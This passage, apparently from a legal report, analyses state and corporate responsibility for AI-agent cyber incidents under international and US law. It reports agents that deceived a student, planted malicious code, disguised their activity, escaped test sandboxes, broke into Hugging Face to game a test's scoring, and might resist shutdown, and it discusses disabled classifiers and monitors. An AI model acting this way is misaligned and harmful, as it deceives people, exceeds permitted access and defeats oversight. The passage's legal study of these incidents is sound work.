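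The analogy has a textual problem, though. Article 7 refers to an "organ, person or entity". According to a United Nations record of the International Law Commission's debates, one member took "person" in Article 4 to mean a natural or legal person, and an AI agent is neither. If, as Gupta argues, the Articles cover only human beings and bodies made up of them, then software cannot count as a disobedient official under Article 7. The staff weren't disobedient either, since they had permission to run the test as they did.

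Article 4 already gives the better answer. Officials launched the agents as part of their duties, so the operation was the institute's conduct, just as Gaeta argues that an attack is the state's act whatever weapon its forces use. Boutin's approach leads to the same conclusion because the human choices are easy to identify. Officials opened the internet connection, switched off the filters and did not use monitoring that could block actions as they happened. Article 7 only stops the UK from arguing that the institute cannot have been acting as the institute when its agents attacked strangers, because it has no authority to do so.

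This reasoning does not cover every possible consequence of the test. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. The agents that found its accounts were also the institute's, so the UK answers for them too. If a stranger's agent had followed the instructions, the UK would not have to answer for its conduct simply because a British agent wrote them.

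### The developer's part

Anthropic built Mythos 5 and OpenAI built the model behind the other two actions, but this does not make the British test attributable to the United States. Both are private companies, and there is no published evidence that the US government instructed them or took part. The International Law Commission explains that the same conduct can be attributable to several states at once. Each state still needs its own link to the conduct under the attribution rules, and a company's nationality is not such a link.

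The developer's role might matter in a dispute between the UK and Anthropic. The UK could cite the October figures to argue that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to attack outsiders. Anthropic could reply that the institute had switched off the filters and left internet access open. Depending on their contract, one might owe the other money, but this would not reduce what the UK owed another state.

Britain could not easily claim force majeure by blaming an unpredictable model either. Article 23 excludes that defence if the situation is due to the conduct of the state invoking it, alone or in combination with other factors. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Narayan went further, saying that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, including this one.

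### Is sovereignty a rule in cyberspace?

Besides attributing the conduct to a state, a claimant must show that it broke international law, and lying to a student on a public website does not obviously do so.

The most promising candidate is territorial sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. A government generally may not send police to search a house in another country without that country's consent. States disagree about whether a similar prohibition applies when a government agency enters only through a network.

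The UK says that sovereignty does not create a separate prohibition on cyber operations, beyond the existing ban on intervention. In a 2018 speech, the Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty was fundamental to the international system but said there was "no such rule as a matter of current international law". The government repeated this view in a 2021 paper for a group of UN experts.

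States on the other side say no special cyber rule is needed. Territorial sovereignty already prohibits unauthorised military flights through another state's airspace, and they see no reason to treat entry by cable differently. Defenders of the British view answer that customary law depends on what states do, and that states constantly enter foreign networks to spy without treating every intrusion as unlawful. But states usually do so secretly and deny it when caught, so the practice is weak evidence that they think they have a right to do it.

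The states that accept the rule also disagree about how much interference breaches it.

| Position on sovereignty in cyberspace | Who has taken it | What follows for the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| A state breaches it by unauthorised access or by causing effects, with no clear minimum of harm | African Union (2024); France (2019) takes a similarly strict view | A breach is arguable, if using false accounts on a public site counts as unauthorised access or the code had effects |
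| A state breaches it only if the effects pass some threshold | Germany (2021) | Probably no breach, since investigators found no damage and no lost service |
| Remote operations are not automatically unlawful, though some may be | United States (2021) | Probably no breach, without more serious effects |
| There is no separate rule | United Kingdom (2018 and 2021) | No breach, unless the conduct was also a prohibited intervention or use of force |

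Even the strictest position leaves room for argument. The agents did not have to break into GitHub, because it lets the public register, although they broke its terms and disguised who was using the accounts. The rejected code never entered the project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir ran it in his own isolated environment to check whether it was malicious. This is the closest the test came to a British program operating on someone else's machine, but Demir chose to run the code and apparently contained the result.

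The law of state responsibility has no general offence of attempt, so a claimant would have difficulty arguing that the agent failed only by luck. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice distinguished a wrongful act from the preparations for it. The attack on the project's users never happened, but the false accounts and messages were complete acts and might themselves breach an obligation.

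These positions are evidence of customary law, and a state can't choose whichever version suits its claim. A tribunal would have to decide whether the rule exists and where its threshold lies. The UK might then argue that it was not bound because it had persistently objected while the rule was forming. That would raise the question of whether the rule was new or just the ordinary rule on territory. In practice, the American position matters most, because Demir and GitHub are in the United States, and a government is unlikely to press a claim that would restrict its own cyber operations.

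### Non-intervention

The UK accepts that the ban on intervention applies online. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice described prohibited intervention as coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. In 2022 the British Attorney General, Suella Braverman, gave examples of prohibited online intervention that included disrupting energy supplies, essential medical care and elections.

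The July incident falls far short of that standard. The agent pressured the developer of a network scanner to accept a change, and was not trying to make the United States or any other government do anything.

A more successful agent would have exposed a weakness in the British position. If the developer had accepted the code and it had spread to companies abroad and stopped their systems working, Germany would probably have treated the serious loss of function as a violation of sovereignty. Under the British approach, the injured state would have to show coercion or a use of force, but an agent trying to solve a test might cause the damage without anyone seeking to coerce a government. The UK would face the same difficulty if a foreign agency's agent did this to British companies. Requiring coercion makes more sense for operations that governments plan than for accidents with software that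 finds its own methods.

### Who could claim

Any breach of territorial sovereignty would injure the state whose territory was affected. The United States is the obvious candidate because Demir was in Texas, but it would need better evidence than has been published about which machines the agent reached and where they were. The published accounts don't give the developer's nationality or location, so another state might also have an interest.

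Turkey could in principle take up Demir's case through diplomatic protection, by which a state brings a claim for a wrong to one of its nationals. His residence in Texas does not affect this, and the United States could not bring the claim if he has only Turkish nationality. An injured person normally has to try the responsible state's own courts first. The Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make an exception for people with no relevant connection to that state. This seems to fit Demir, whose only contact with the British agency was through an AI agent that lied to him online.

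Turkey's main difficulty would be proving a breach, because it would have to identify an obligation that the UK owed to Turkey and violated in its treatment of Demir. No settled rule of international law prohibits a foreign agency from arguing dishonestly with someone about computer code, and nobody has reported that Demir suffered a loss.

GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, and Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal ground when an agent does this. Such a claim belongs in a national court, where the UK might plead immunity. The United States could represent GitHub internationally because it is an American company, but under the Commission's commentary, a state's breach of contract does not violate international law without something more.

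The test may also raise a question of criminal law. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking statute, and whether any affected parties were considering legal action. The Cabinet Office did not immediately answer. A prosecution could at least establish facts useful to a state bringing a claim.

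### Reparation without damage

A lack of damage limits the remedy more than it limits a state's responsibility. The International Law Commission quotes the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* award, which held that "any violation by a State of any obligation" gives rise to responsibility. A state can therefore be responsible for an intrusion that caused no damage, unless territorial sovereignty is one of the obligations that require damage.

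Reparation can take the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction. Restitution would mean undoing what the agents did where possible, and the institute has already worked with GitHub to remove what they left behind. Compensation covers losses that can be valued in money. GitHub's clean-up costs might qualify if they resulted from a breach of international law, but they would probably be small. Satisfaction covers injury that the other two forms cannot repair, and may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology.

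The United Kingdom has lost such a case. In November 1946, the Royal Navy swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent, after explosions there had killed British sailors. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. The court held that declaring the violation was sufficient satisfaction, and it awarded Albania no money. A state that proved a breach in the July incident could probably expect a similar outcome.

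Notification mattered here, although the ILC Articles do not list it as a form of reparation. The institute told GitHub before publishing its report, and SC Media reports that it also contacted Demir, the project's developer, Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists CAISI, a US government body, among those the institute brought in. That would be useful notice to the US government, but a blog comment is weak evidence of it. Notice lets the people affected check their systems. In this case it also solved the technical attribution problem, giving potential claimants more evidence than most states provide. Demir had thought he was arguing with a human hacker, and the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the public posts alone might have misled an investigator.

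An injured state could also ask for assurances against a repeat. AISI has promised real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and it published an update on its security changes on 1 October. Those measures are a stronger assurance than a promise to write clearer instructions, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in the replays even when explicitly told not to. The government presented the changes as good security practice, without accepting that it owed them to anyone.

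AISI published a frank account of its mistakes, but neither that account nor Narayan's statement contains an apology. Admitting that a test was badly set up is different from acknowledging a breach of international law. The UK could apologise to Demir and the developer without conceding a breach, much as the United States expressed regret over Flight 655 without admitting liability. The UK would give up little by doing so, and given the *Corfu Channel* precedent, a claimant could not count on winning much more than an apology.

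## Hackers and contractors running AI agents for a state

Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of its own test, so nobody had to prove who ran the agents. A government that uses hackers usually denies it. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on organisations around the world. China rejected the accusation. In August 2026, the United States announced a programme under which private companies will break into foreign computers on its behalf. In both cases, attribution depends on how the people running the software are connected to a government.

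### What GTG-1002 did

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on about thirty targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts.

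It estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, finding weaknesses, and sorting stolen data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion to decide when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The agent sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so people also had to check its results. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the hackers as having shifted from operators to supervisors.

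China replied the day after Anthropic made its accusation public. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers, according to *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story in The Star. The company may have good reasons for protecting its methods, but a court would need the evidence behind the assessment.

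"State-sponsored" is also not a legal category. It could describe intelligence officers, a company with a government contract, or criminals whom officials pay or simply tolerate. If the hackers were intelligence officers, Article 4 of the ILC Articles would attribute their official conduct to China without proof that a superior had controlled them. The same would be true of a nominally private group that depended completely on the state, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) very rarely finds such dependence.

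A single group can also work in more than one way. In March 2025, American prosecutors alleged that the Chinese company i-Soon sometimes hacked at the request of Chinese security agencies and sometimes hacked on its own initiative, then tried to sell the agencies the stolen data. The distinction between ordering a theft and buying the stolen data afterward is important under Article 8.

### How much control is enough

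Under Article 8, private conduct can be attributed to a state on the basis of the state's instructions, direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke international law.

The simplest basis for holding a state responsible for what hackers or contractors do is that they acted on its instructions. In early 1984, people paid by an American government agency laid mines in Nicaraguan ports on its instructions. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held the United States responsible for the mining, although the people who did it were not American officials.

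Nicaragua also asked the Court to attribute the abuses of the contras to the United States, which had financed, trained and equipped these rebels. The Court refused because the contras could have committed the abuses without American control. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

In 1999, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected that test as too strict for organised armed groups. It was hearing the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, and some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international. That depended on whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The judges held that "overall control" was enough, which required Yugoslavia to have helped plan and supervise the forces' military operations as well as financing and equipping them. But for individuals,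 or groups without a military structure, they still required the state to have given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards.

The ICJ returned to the subject in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible because it had supported them. The Court accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but said that using it for state responsibility stretched the necessary connection "almost to breaking point". It found no proof that Serbia had instructed the killers or had effective control of the massacre, but held that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide.

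A state suing another before the ICJ should therefore expect to face the effective control test. Critics rightly say that this test lets governments avoid responsibility by paying and training hackers but leaving them to choose the targets. But the overall control test would make a government answer for crimes it neither ordered nor knew about. It would also let an injured state take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a wrongdoer comply, against a government only loosely connected to the hackers.

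### The tests applied to GTG-1002

No court has ruled on the campaign. The table lists Article 8 as the rule that applies and the Tadić test as a second possibility, assuming the hackers were not officials.

| Basis | What an injured state would have to prove | Evidence that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Chinese officials told the group to carry out these intrusions | A target list from a government office, a contract describing the task, or testimony from someone who received the order |
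| Effective control | Officials directed the particular intrusions and could have stopped them | Officials' approvals at the agent's decision points, or messages telling the group to continue, change course or stop |
| Overall control | The group was organised along military lines, and officials helped plan and supervise its operations as well as funding it | A chain of command, regular planning meetings with officials, and records of pay and equipment |

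Anthropic's published findings satisfy none of these tests. Anthropic describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, which fits either an intelligence service or a contractor collecting material it hopes to sell. The group apparently passed its access to other teams after some intrusions, which suggests a larger organisation but does not show who ran it.

Overall control might not help, although it looks easier to prove, because a few hackers sharing a server have little in common with the army in *Tadić*. Under the tribunal's reasoning, if the group had no military structure, its acts would count as the state's only if the state had given specific instructions or publicly approved the acts afterwards.

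The ICJ requires stronger proof for graver accusations. In *Bosnian Genocide*, it required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charges were exceptionally grave, and a claim about espionage would probably not face such a high standard. The Court also makes some allowance when the other state controls the evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, it let the United Kingdom rely more freely on inference to show that Albania had known about mines in its waters, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt, but it would not presume knowledge just because the mines were there. By the same logic, tracing an attack to a computer in China would not prove that the Chinese government was behind it.

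Even with conclusive evidence of attribution, a claim would still have to show that the state breached an international obligation, and states disagree about whether entering a foreign network to copy data breaches one.

### Controlling the hackers and controlling the agent

Article 8 is about a state's relationship with people, which is separate from those people's control over their software. Nearly all the public evidence about GTG-1002 concerns the software. It shows that people picked the targets and made the main decisions, so the agent acted on the hackers' behalf, but it gives little indication of who the hackers were working for.

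If investigators found an order from a Chinese official to break into a particular foreign ministry, the 80 to 90% figure would hardly matter. The official would have instructed the intrusion whether a person or a program found the way in.

Samuli Haataja defends this view in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). He treats autonomous software as a tool, so the state's instructions to the hackers are in effect translated into the software's programming. If attribution rests on effective control instead, he asks whether the state controlled the hackers when they programmed and launched the software. He argues that what the software then does by itself doesn't break the connection to the state.

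The Tallinn Manual, an influential expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, says that effective control includes the ability to order a halt to activities already under way. GTG-1002 could apparently stop its agent, which waited for approval at important points, but nobody could send a stop order to an agent working inside a network with no outside connection.

Haataja's answer is still preferable for an agent of that kind, because otherwise a state could avoid responsibility by making its software impossible to recall. But it makes control at launch look much like an instruction to launch. A claimant with evidence of an instruction would do better to rely on the instruction and keep effective control as a fallback.

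### When the agent goes beyond its orders

Article 7, which makes a state answer for officials who disobey orders, does not apply to people whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If they go further than the instructions, attribution depends on whether their conduct was, in the commentary's words, "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". But if the state has effective control over them, their conduct remains attributable to it even if they ignore particular instructions.

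The Tallinn Manual's examples suggest when a contractor's cyberattacks are attributable to the state that hired it. If a state has a company attack another country's industrial control systems and the malware spreads to a third country, the damage there is also attributable to the state. But the state is not responsible for an attack if the company takes malware meant for one country and uses it against another.

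Haataja applies the same reasoning to autonomous software. In his example, a state instructs hackers to sabotage a uranium enrichment plant, and their software unexpectedly damages a plant in another country as well. He would attribute the damage at both plants to the state, because the hackers built and released the software for the mission and failed to limit it properly.

This distinction works well for many things an AI agent might do. If officials tell hackers to copy a ministry's emails, and the hackers' agent finds that a stolen password also opens a hospital's network and searches it, that search is incidental to the mission. If the hackers then use the agent to lock the hospital's files and keep the ransom, they are acting for themselves.

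An agent that drifts from its task is harder to classify. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, a summary of IAPS research, warns that design flaws could cause such drift in highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. The research defines these as systems that can independently carry out operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. An agent that drifted might acquire computing power for itself or resist being shut down.

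Haataja's argument relies on the software always pursuing the goal people gave it. That was a reasonable description of Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, because Stuxnet's creators had written all its functions into its code. But a language-model agent's behaviour comes largely from training, so its operators can't assume it will always stick to the assigned goal.

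If the hospital's computers end up running copies of the agent that no longer do anything connected with the ministry, the state will argue that this clearly went beyond the mission. It could also quote the commentary, which excludes peripheral conduct that "escaped from the State's direction or control". The injured state's best reply is that the hackers released a system known to drift, as they had been told to. That might persuade a tribunal, but the injured state would have a stronger argument if a ministry had run the same agent, because under Article 4 the operation would have been the ministry's conduct from the start. A state that uses outsiders therefore gets some legal protection from an agent's least predictable behaviour.

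### Adopting the hackers' work

A state can also take responsibility for an operation after it has happened, as Iran did with the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. Iranian leaders quickly congratulated the militants who seized it on 4 November 1979, but the ICJ held that this did not make the seizure an act of Iran. The continued occupation became an act of Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini decreed on 17 November that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah.

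Under Article 11, China would not adopt the hacking as its own merely by praising the hackers, and it has denied the accusation altogether. Nor would quietly using the stolen documents be enough, because China would not have acknowledged the hacking as its own. But if GTG-1002 passed its access to an intelligence agency and the agency's officers logged in, those officers' intrusions would be new state conduct under Article 4.

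Leaks are also a poor substitute for acknowledgement. Haataja cites two scholars who concluded that American officials' remarks in press reports that their government was behind Stuxnet would not satisfy Article 11, which requires the highest levels of government to clearly adopt the conduct. A state can also adopt one of a group's operations without adopting everything else the group has done.

### American companies breaking into foreign computers

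On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum that created the American programme. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs a federal body, the National Coordination Center, to authorise private American companies to act against foreign criminal groups "under the control and oversight of the Federal Government". It covers two kinds of operation:

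- Surveillance operations collect information from computer systems by getting in without permission, or by exceeding the access that the owner allowed, while trying to remain undetected.
- Effects operations manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy systems, the data on them, or physical infrastructure that they control.

The memorandum lets companies hack only if they pass vetting and sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. Two executive directors, one from each department, must review every planned operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law.

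The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. It cannot be part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction, so a group like GTG-1002 could conceivably qualify if it took only some of its work from Beijing. Officials are to assume that a group has no such tie unless clear intelligence establishes one. That assumption binds only American officials, so if the target turned out to be a foreign intelligence unit, the United States would still have attacked an organ of another state.

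The memorandum does not mention AI agents, but Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that nothing in it excludes them and says the administration is probably open to companies using agents that run for long periods. The directors had 60 days to write operating procedures. In August, *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the American think tank CSIS, criticised the memorandum for lacking details that would determine whether the programme succeeded.

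### Delegated authority or government orders

Article 5 covers private bodies while they use governmental authority that national law has given them. Private guards running a public prison are a standard example. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a company with legal authority to conduct an offensive cyber operation against another state, which is closer to the American programme.

Article 5 covers conduct only if the law authorises it as an exercise of public authority. A statute that merely permitted every business to hack back at intruders might therefore fall outside it. The American programme looks more like delegated police work, because the companies take part in federal law enforcement operations that they could not lawfully conduct on their own.

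The United States could answer that it has delegated nothing, since its officials approve each operation and the companies only carry it out. That argument might defeat a claim under Article 5, but it would practically concede one under Article 8, because a written order to carry out a particular operation is about as clear an instruction as a claimant could find.

American law makes it hard for the government to distance itself from the companies. The main federal hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. The White House describes the companies' operations in nearly the same words and stresses that the government controls those operations. This wording helps protect the companies from prosecution at home, but a foreign government could quote it as evidence that the operations are attributable to the United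 States. Whether a company would also have immunity in a foreign court is a separate question.

The choice between Articles 5 and 8 matters most when an operation goes wrong. Under Article 5, a claimant must show that the company was using its official powers, but not that the US government controlled the particular intrusion. Article 7 also applies, so the United States would be responsible even if the company exceeded its approval, as long as it was acting in its official capacity. Article 8 requires no delegated authority and covers work that isn't governmental. But the claimant must prove that the company acted on US instructions or under US direction or control, and the United States could argue that the company went beyond its mission.

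Suppose US officials approve an operation to disable a fraud ring's server, and the company's agent also shuts down a telephone network in a neighbouring country, which the written approval excluded. Under Articles 5 and 7, that exclusion would not help the United States. Under Article 8, the shutdown would probably count as incidental to the operation if the agent had assessed it as necessary to reach the server, but the United States could dispute this more easily.

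If a company discovers that an operation is exceeding its limits, the memorandum says it must stop the operation, reduce the intrusion's effects on the wrong people and notify the National Coordination Center immediately. The examples all concern American people or systems, but the duty is not limited to them. The government's power to set and enforce those limits is useful evidence of control for a foreign claimant.

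None of this makes the companies' other work attributable to the United States. They may still carry out lawful defensive operations for themselves, and a company that secretly used its agent to steal from a competitor would be acting privately. An injured state might have trouble telling private operations from state ones, because the same company could be using the same agent and servers for both.

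### One approval for a long campaign

A long-running agent could weaken the requirement that officials approve every operation. They might approve one intrusion into one server, or a three-month plan to disrupt a criminal network that lets the agent choose the servers. The memorandum calls for standard templates for identifying targets but does not define how much a single approval may cover.

The ICJ said in *Bosnian Genocide* that instructions must relate to each operation in which violations occurred. Lawyers disagree about how specific the instructions must be. James Crawford, who steered the final version of the ILC Articles through the Commission, thought that a state could give open-ended instructions and still answer for acts "conceivably within" their scope. On his view, a vague three-month mandate would make the United States responsible for more of what the agent did. Under a stricter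 reading, officials could weaken a claim against their state by approving less detail, which seems perverse because they are supposed to be supervising.

Just Security recommends real-time monitoring, tamper-proof logs, a built-in way to shut agents down and a narrower list of targets. These proposals are mainly meant to prevent accidents and escalation. They would also make it easier to show that a particular attack was an act of the United States, so some officials writing the procedures may not want them.

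Supplying a model to a state is different from running it on the state's behalf. Just Security cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations. If the agency's own staff ran the model, Article 4 would be enough to attribute the operations to the United States, whatever the terms of Anthropic's contract.

### Does autonomy weaken attribution?

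The argument that an agent's autonomy weakens a state's responsibility starts from the commentary's requirement of a "real link" between the state and the people acting for it. As agents make more of the decisions, official orders determine less of what happens, so the link seems to weaken. Haataja gives the usual answer, that responsibility depends on the state's connection to the people who launched the agent, which the agent's autonomy does not alter. This seems right for nearly everything GTG-1002's agent did. But if an agent abandons its mission, the rules on exceeding instructions give a state that used outsiders a plausible defence.

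Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that responsibility for AI-enabled operations should depend on objective standards such as effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. It may be impossible to reconstruct what anyone intended when software made many of the choices. By those standards, a state that deploys an agent without adequate testing should answer for the harm it could have foreseen.

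That is a sensible way to judge a state's own deployment, but it doesn't replace Article 8 when somebody else deployed the agent. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held the United States responsible for encouraging abuses because it gave the contras a manual on guerrilla warfare when it had reason to know what they might do. The Court did not attribute the abuses themselves to the United States. A government that gives capable agents to reckless hackers might similarly be responsible for its assistance, or for failing to stop the hackers, without their attacks being attributed to it.

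Autonomy has a larger effect on proof. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to vary their behaviour, which would make it harder for investigators to establish recognisable patterns and would shorten the time those patterns last. Attackers can also divide the work among models from different companies, so no provider sees the whole operation. The researchers cite an intrusion into Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. An attacker who ran an open model on private machines would leave no records with any AI company.

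Investigators would also find it harder to argue that only a state could have carried out such a sophisticated attack if a mid-level criminal gang can rent or download the skills of an elite intelligence unit. A campaign that once needed dozens of hackers also needed salaries, managers and an office, all of which could help to prove overall control. When agents do most of the work, fewer people might defect, talk or make a mistake.

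Using an AI agent can also leave investigators more evidence. Because the people in GTG-1002 used Anthropic's service, the company could estimate how much of the work they did and identify the decisions they kept for themselves. The agent also documented its own intrusions in detail, leaving a more complete record than a conventional team of hackers usually would. But these records mainly show how people used the agent. To connect those people to a government, an injured state would still need orders, payments or witnesses.

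In the American programme, the general connection between the government and the companies is public, but evidence that the government approved a particular attack would be missing. A foreign hospital might know that American companies conduct such operations but be unable to prove that one of them had entered its network. The company and the US government would have the approval and the agent's logs, and neither would have much reason to hand them over.

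## OpenAI and Anthropic test agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in their own security tests had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents reached it. Nothing published suggests that a government ordered the tests, so the victims would seek compensation from the companies. Whether the United States had a duty to other countries to restrain the companies is a separate question. National hacking laws are hard to apply here because much of the law depends on what a person intended or knew, and nobody at either company decided to attack the victims.

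### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on hard tasks began to look for help outside the test. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents took part. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring software.

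OpenAI's staff had set the agents tasks that required hacking, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. The company has not published the exact prompt. A court would want to see it, because an instruction to stay inside the test would help OpenAI's defence.

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it explained that staff had switched off the cyber classifiers, as in the British test, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning was not running on this test either. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

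Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company worked out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It had to rebuild some of its machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

Liability may depend on who knew what, and when:

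- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- **5 July:** OpenAI's security staff opened an incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed.
- **11 to 13 July:** The intrusion into Hugging Face reached its peak.
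- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 to 21 July:** An internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

Accounts of the last step differ slightly. Willison (2026), summarising a talk by OpenAI staff, writes that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked because of the attack. This exchange could have happened during the investigation that followed the alert. The late May sighting matters more for liability because it came before the harm.

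### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The agents had been working in, or interacting with, a test environment belonging to the outside evaluator Irregular.

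In its prompt, Anthropic told the agents to find a hidden piece of data and said that everything around them was simulated and that they had no internet access. The prompt did not limit where they could look. The statement about internet access was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic's usual misuse filters and monitoring were off.

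In the most serious incident, agents took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, an agent published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's network.

The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic says it did not know about any of the incidents until it began its review on 23 July. It stopped its cyber tests that day and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

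Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It presented this as good engineering practice, and a court would be unlikely to read the statement as an agreement to pay Irregular's share of any damages.

### Computer crime in the United States

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that one provision of the Act could apply even though nobody meant to attack Hugging Face, because that provision mentions recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks.

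The provision is narrower than this suggests, because it applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage by doing so.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support, but in both the defendant had deliberately sent out the code, whereas OpenAI had been trying to keep its agents contained. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread through university and military computers. He had designed it to get into other people's machines, and an appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't wanted to cause damage. In the other case, Porsche had sent a software update to its customers' cars.

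A prosecutor would do better to rely on what OpenAI knew by July. Staff had seen agents get onto the internet, and the company went on testing. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. That approach might help connect the team that saw the warning in May with the people who restarted the tests. But knowing that agents had reached the internet is not the same as intending them to enter Hugging Face.

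A victim can also sue under the statute, but not over the negligent design or manufacture of software. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a complaint about a badly designed test. Hugging Face could reply that its complaint is about how OpenAI ran the software, not how OpenAI built it.

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, on which a US appeals court ruled on 5 August 2026, raises a different issue under the same statute. Amazon objected to Perplexity's shopping agent, which entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but, Amazon said, without Amazon's. Perplexity built the agent to use sites such as Amazon's, so the dispute is about whose permission counts. The case is useful for firms that build agents to log in to other companies' sites. It is much less relevant to OpenAI, which had no permission from anyone and says it did not want the access.

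In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order may make charges more likely, but it can't remove the requirement of intent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The three lawsuits described below are civil, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of them.

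### California's hacking law

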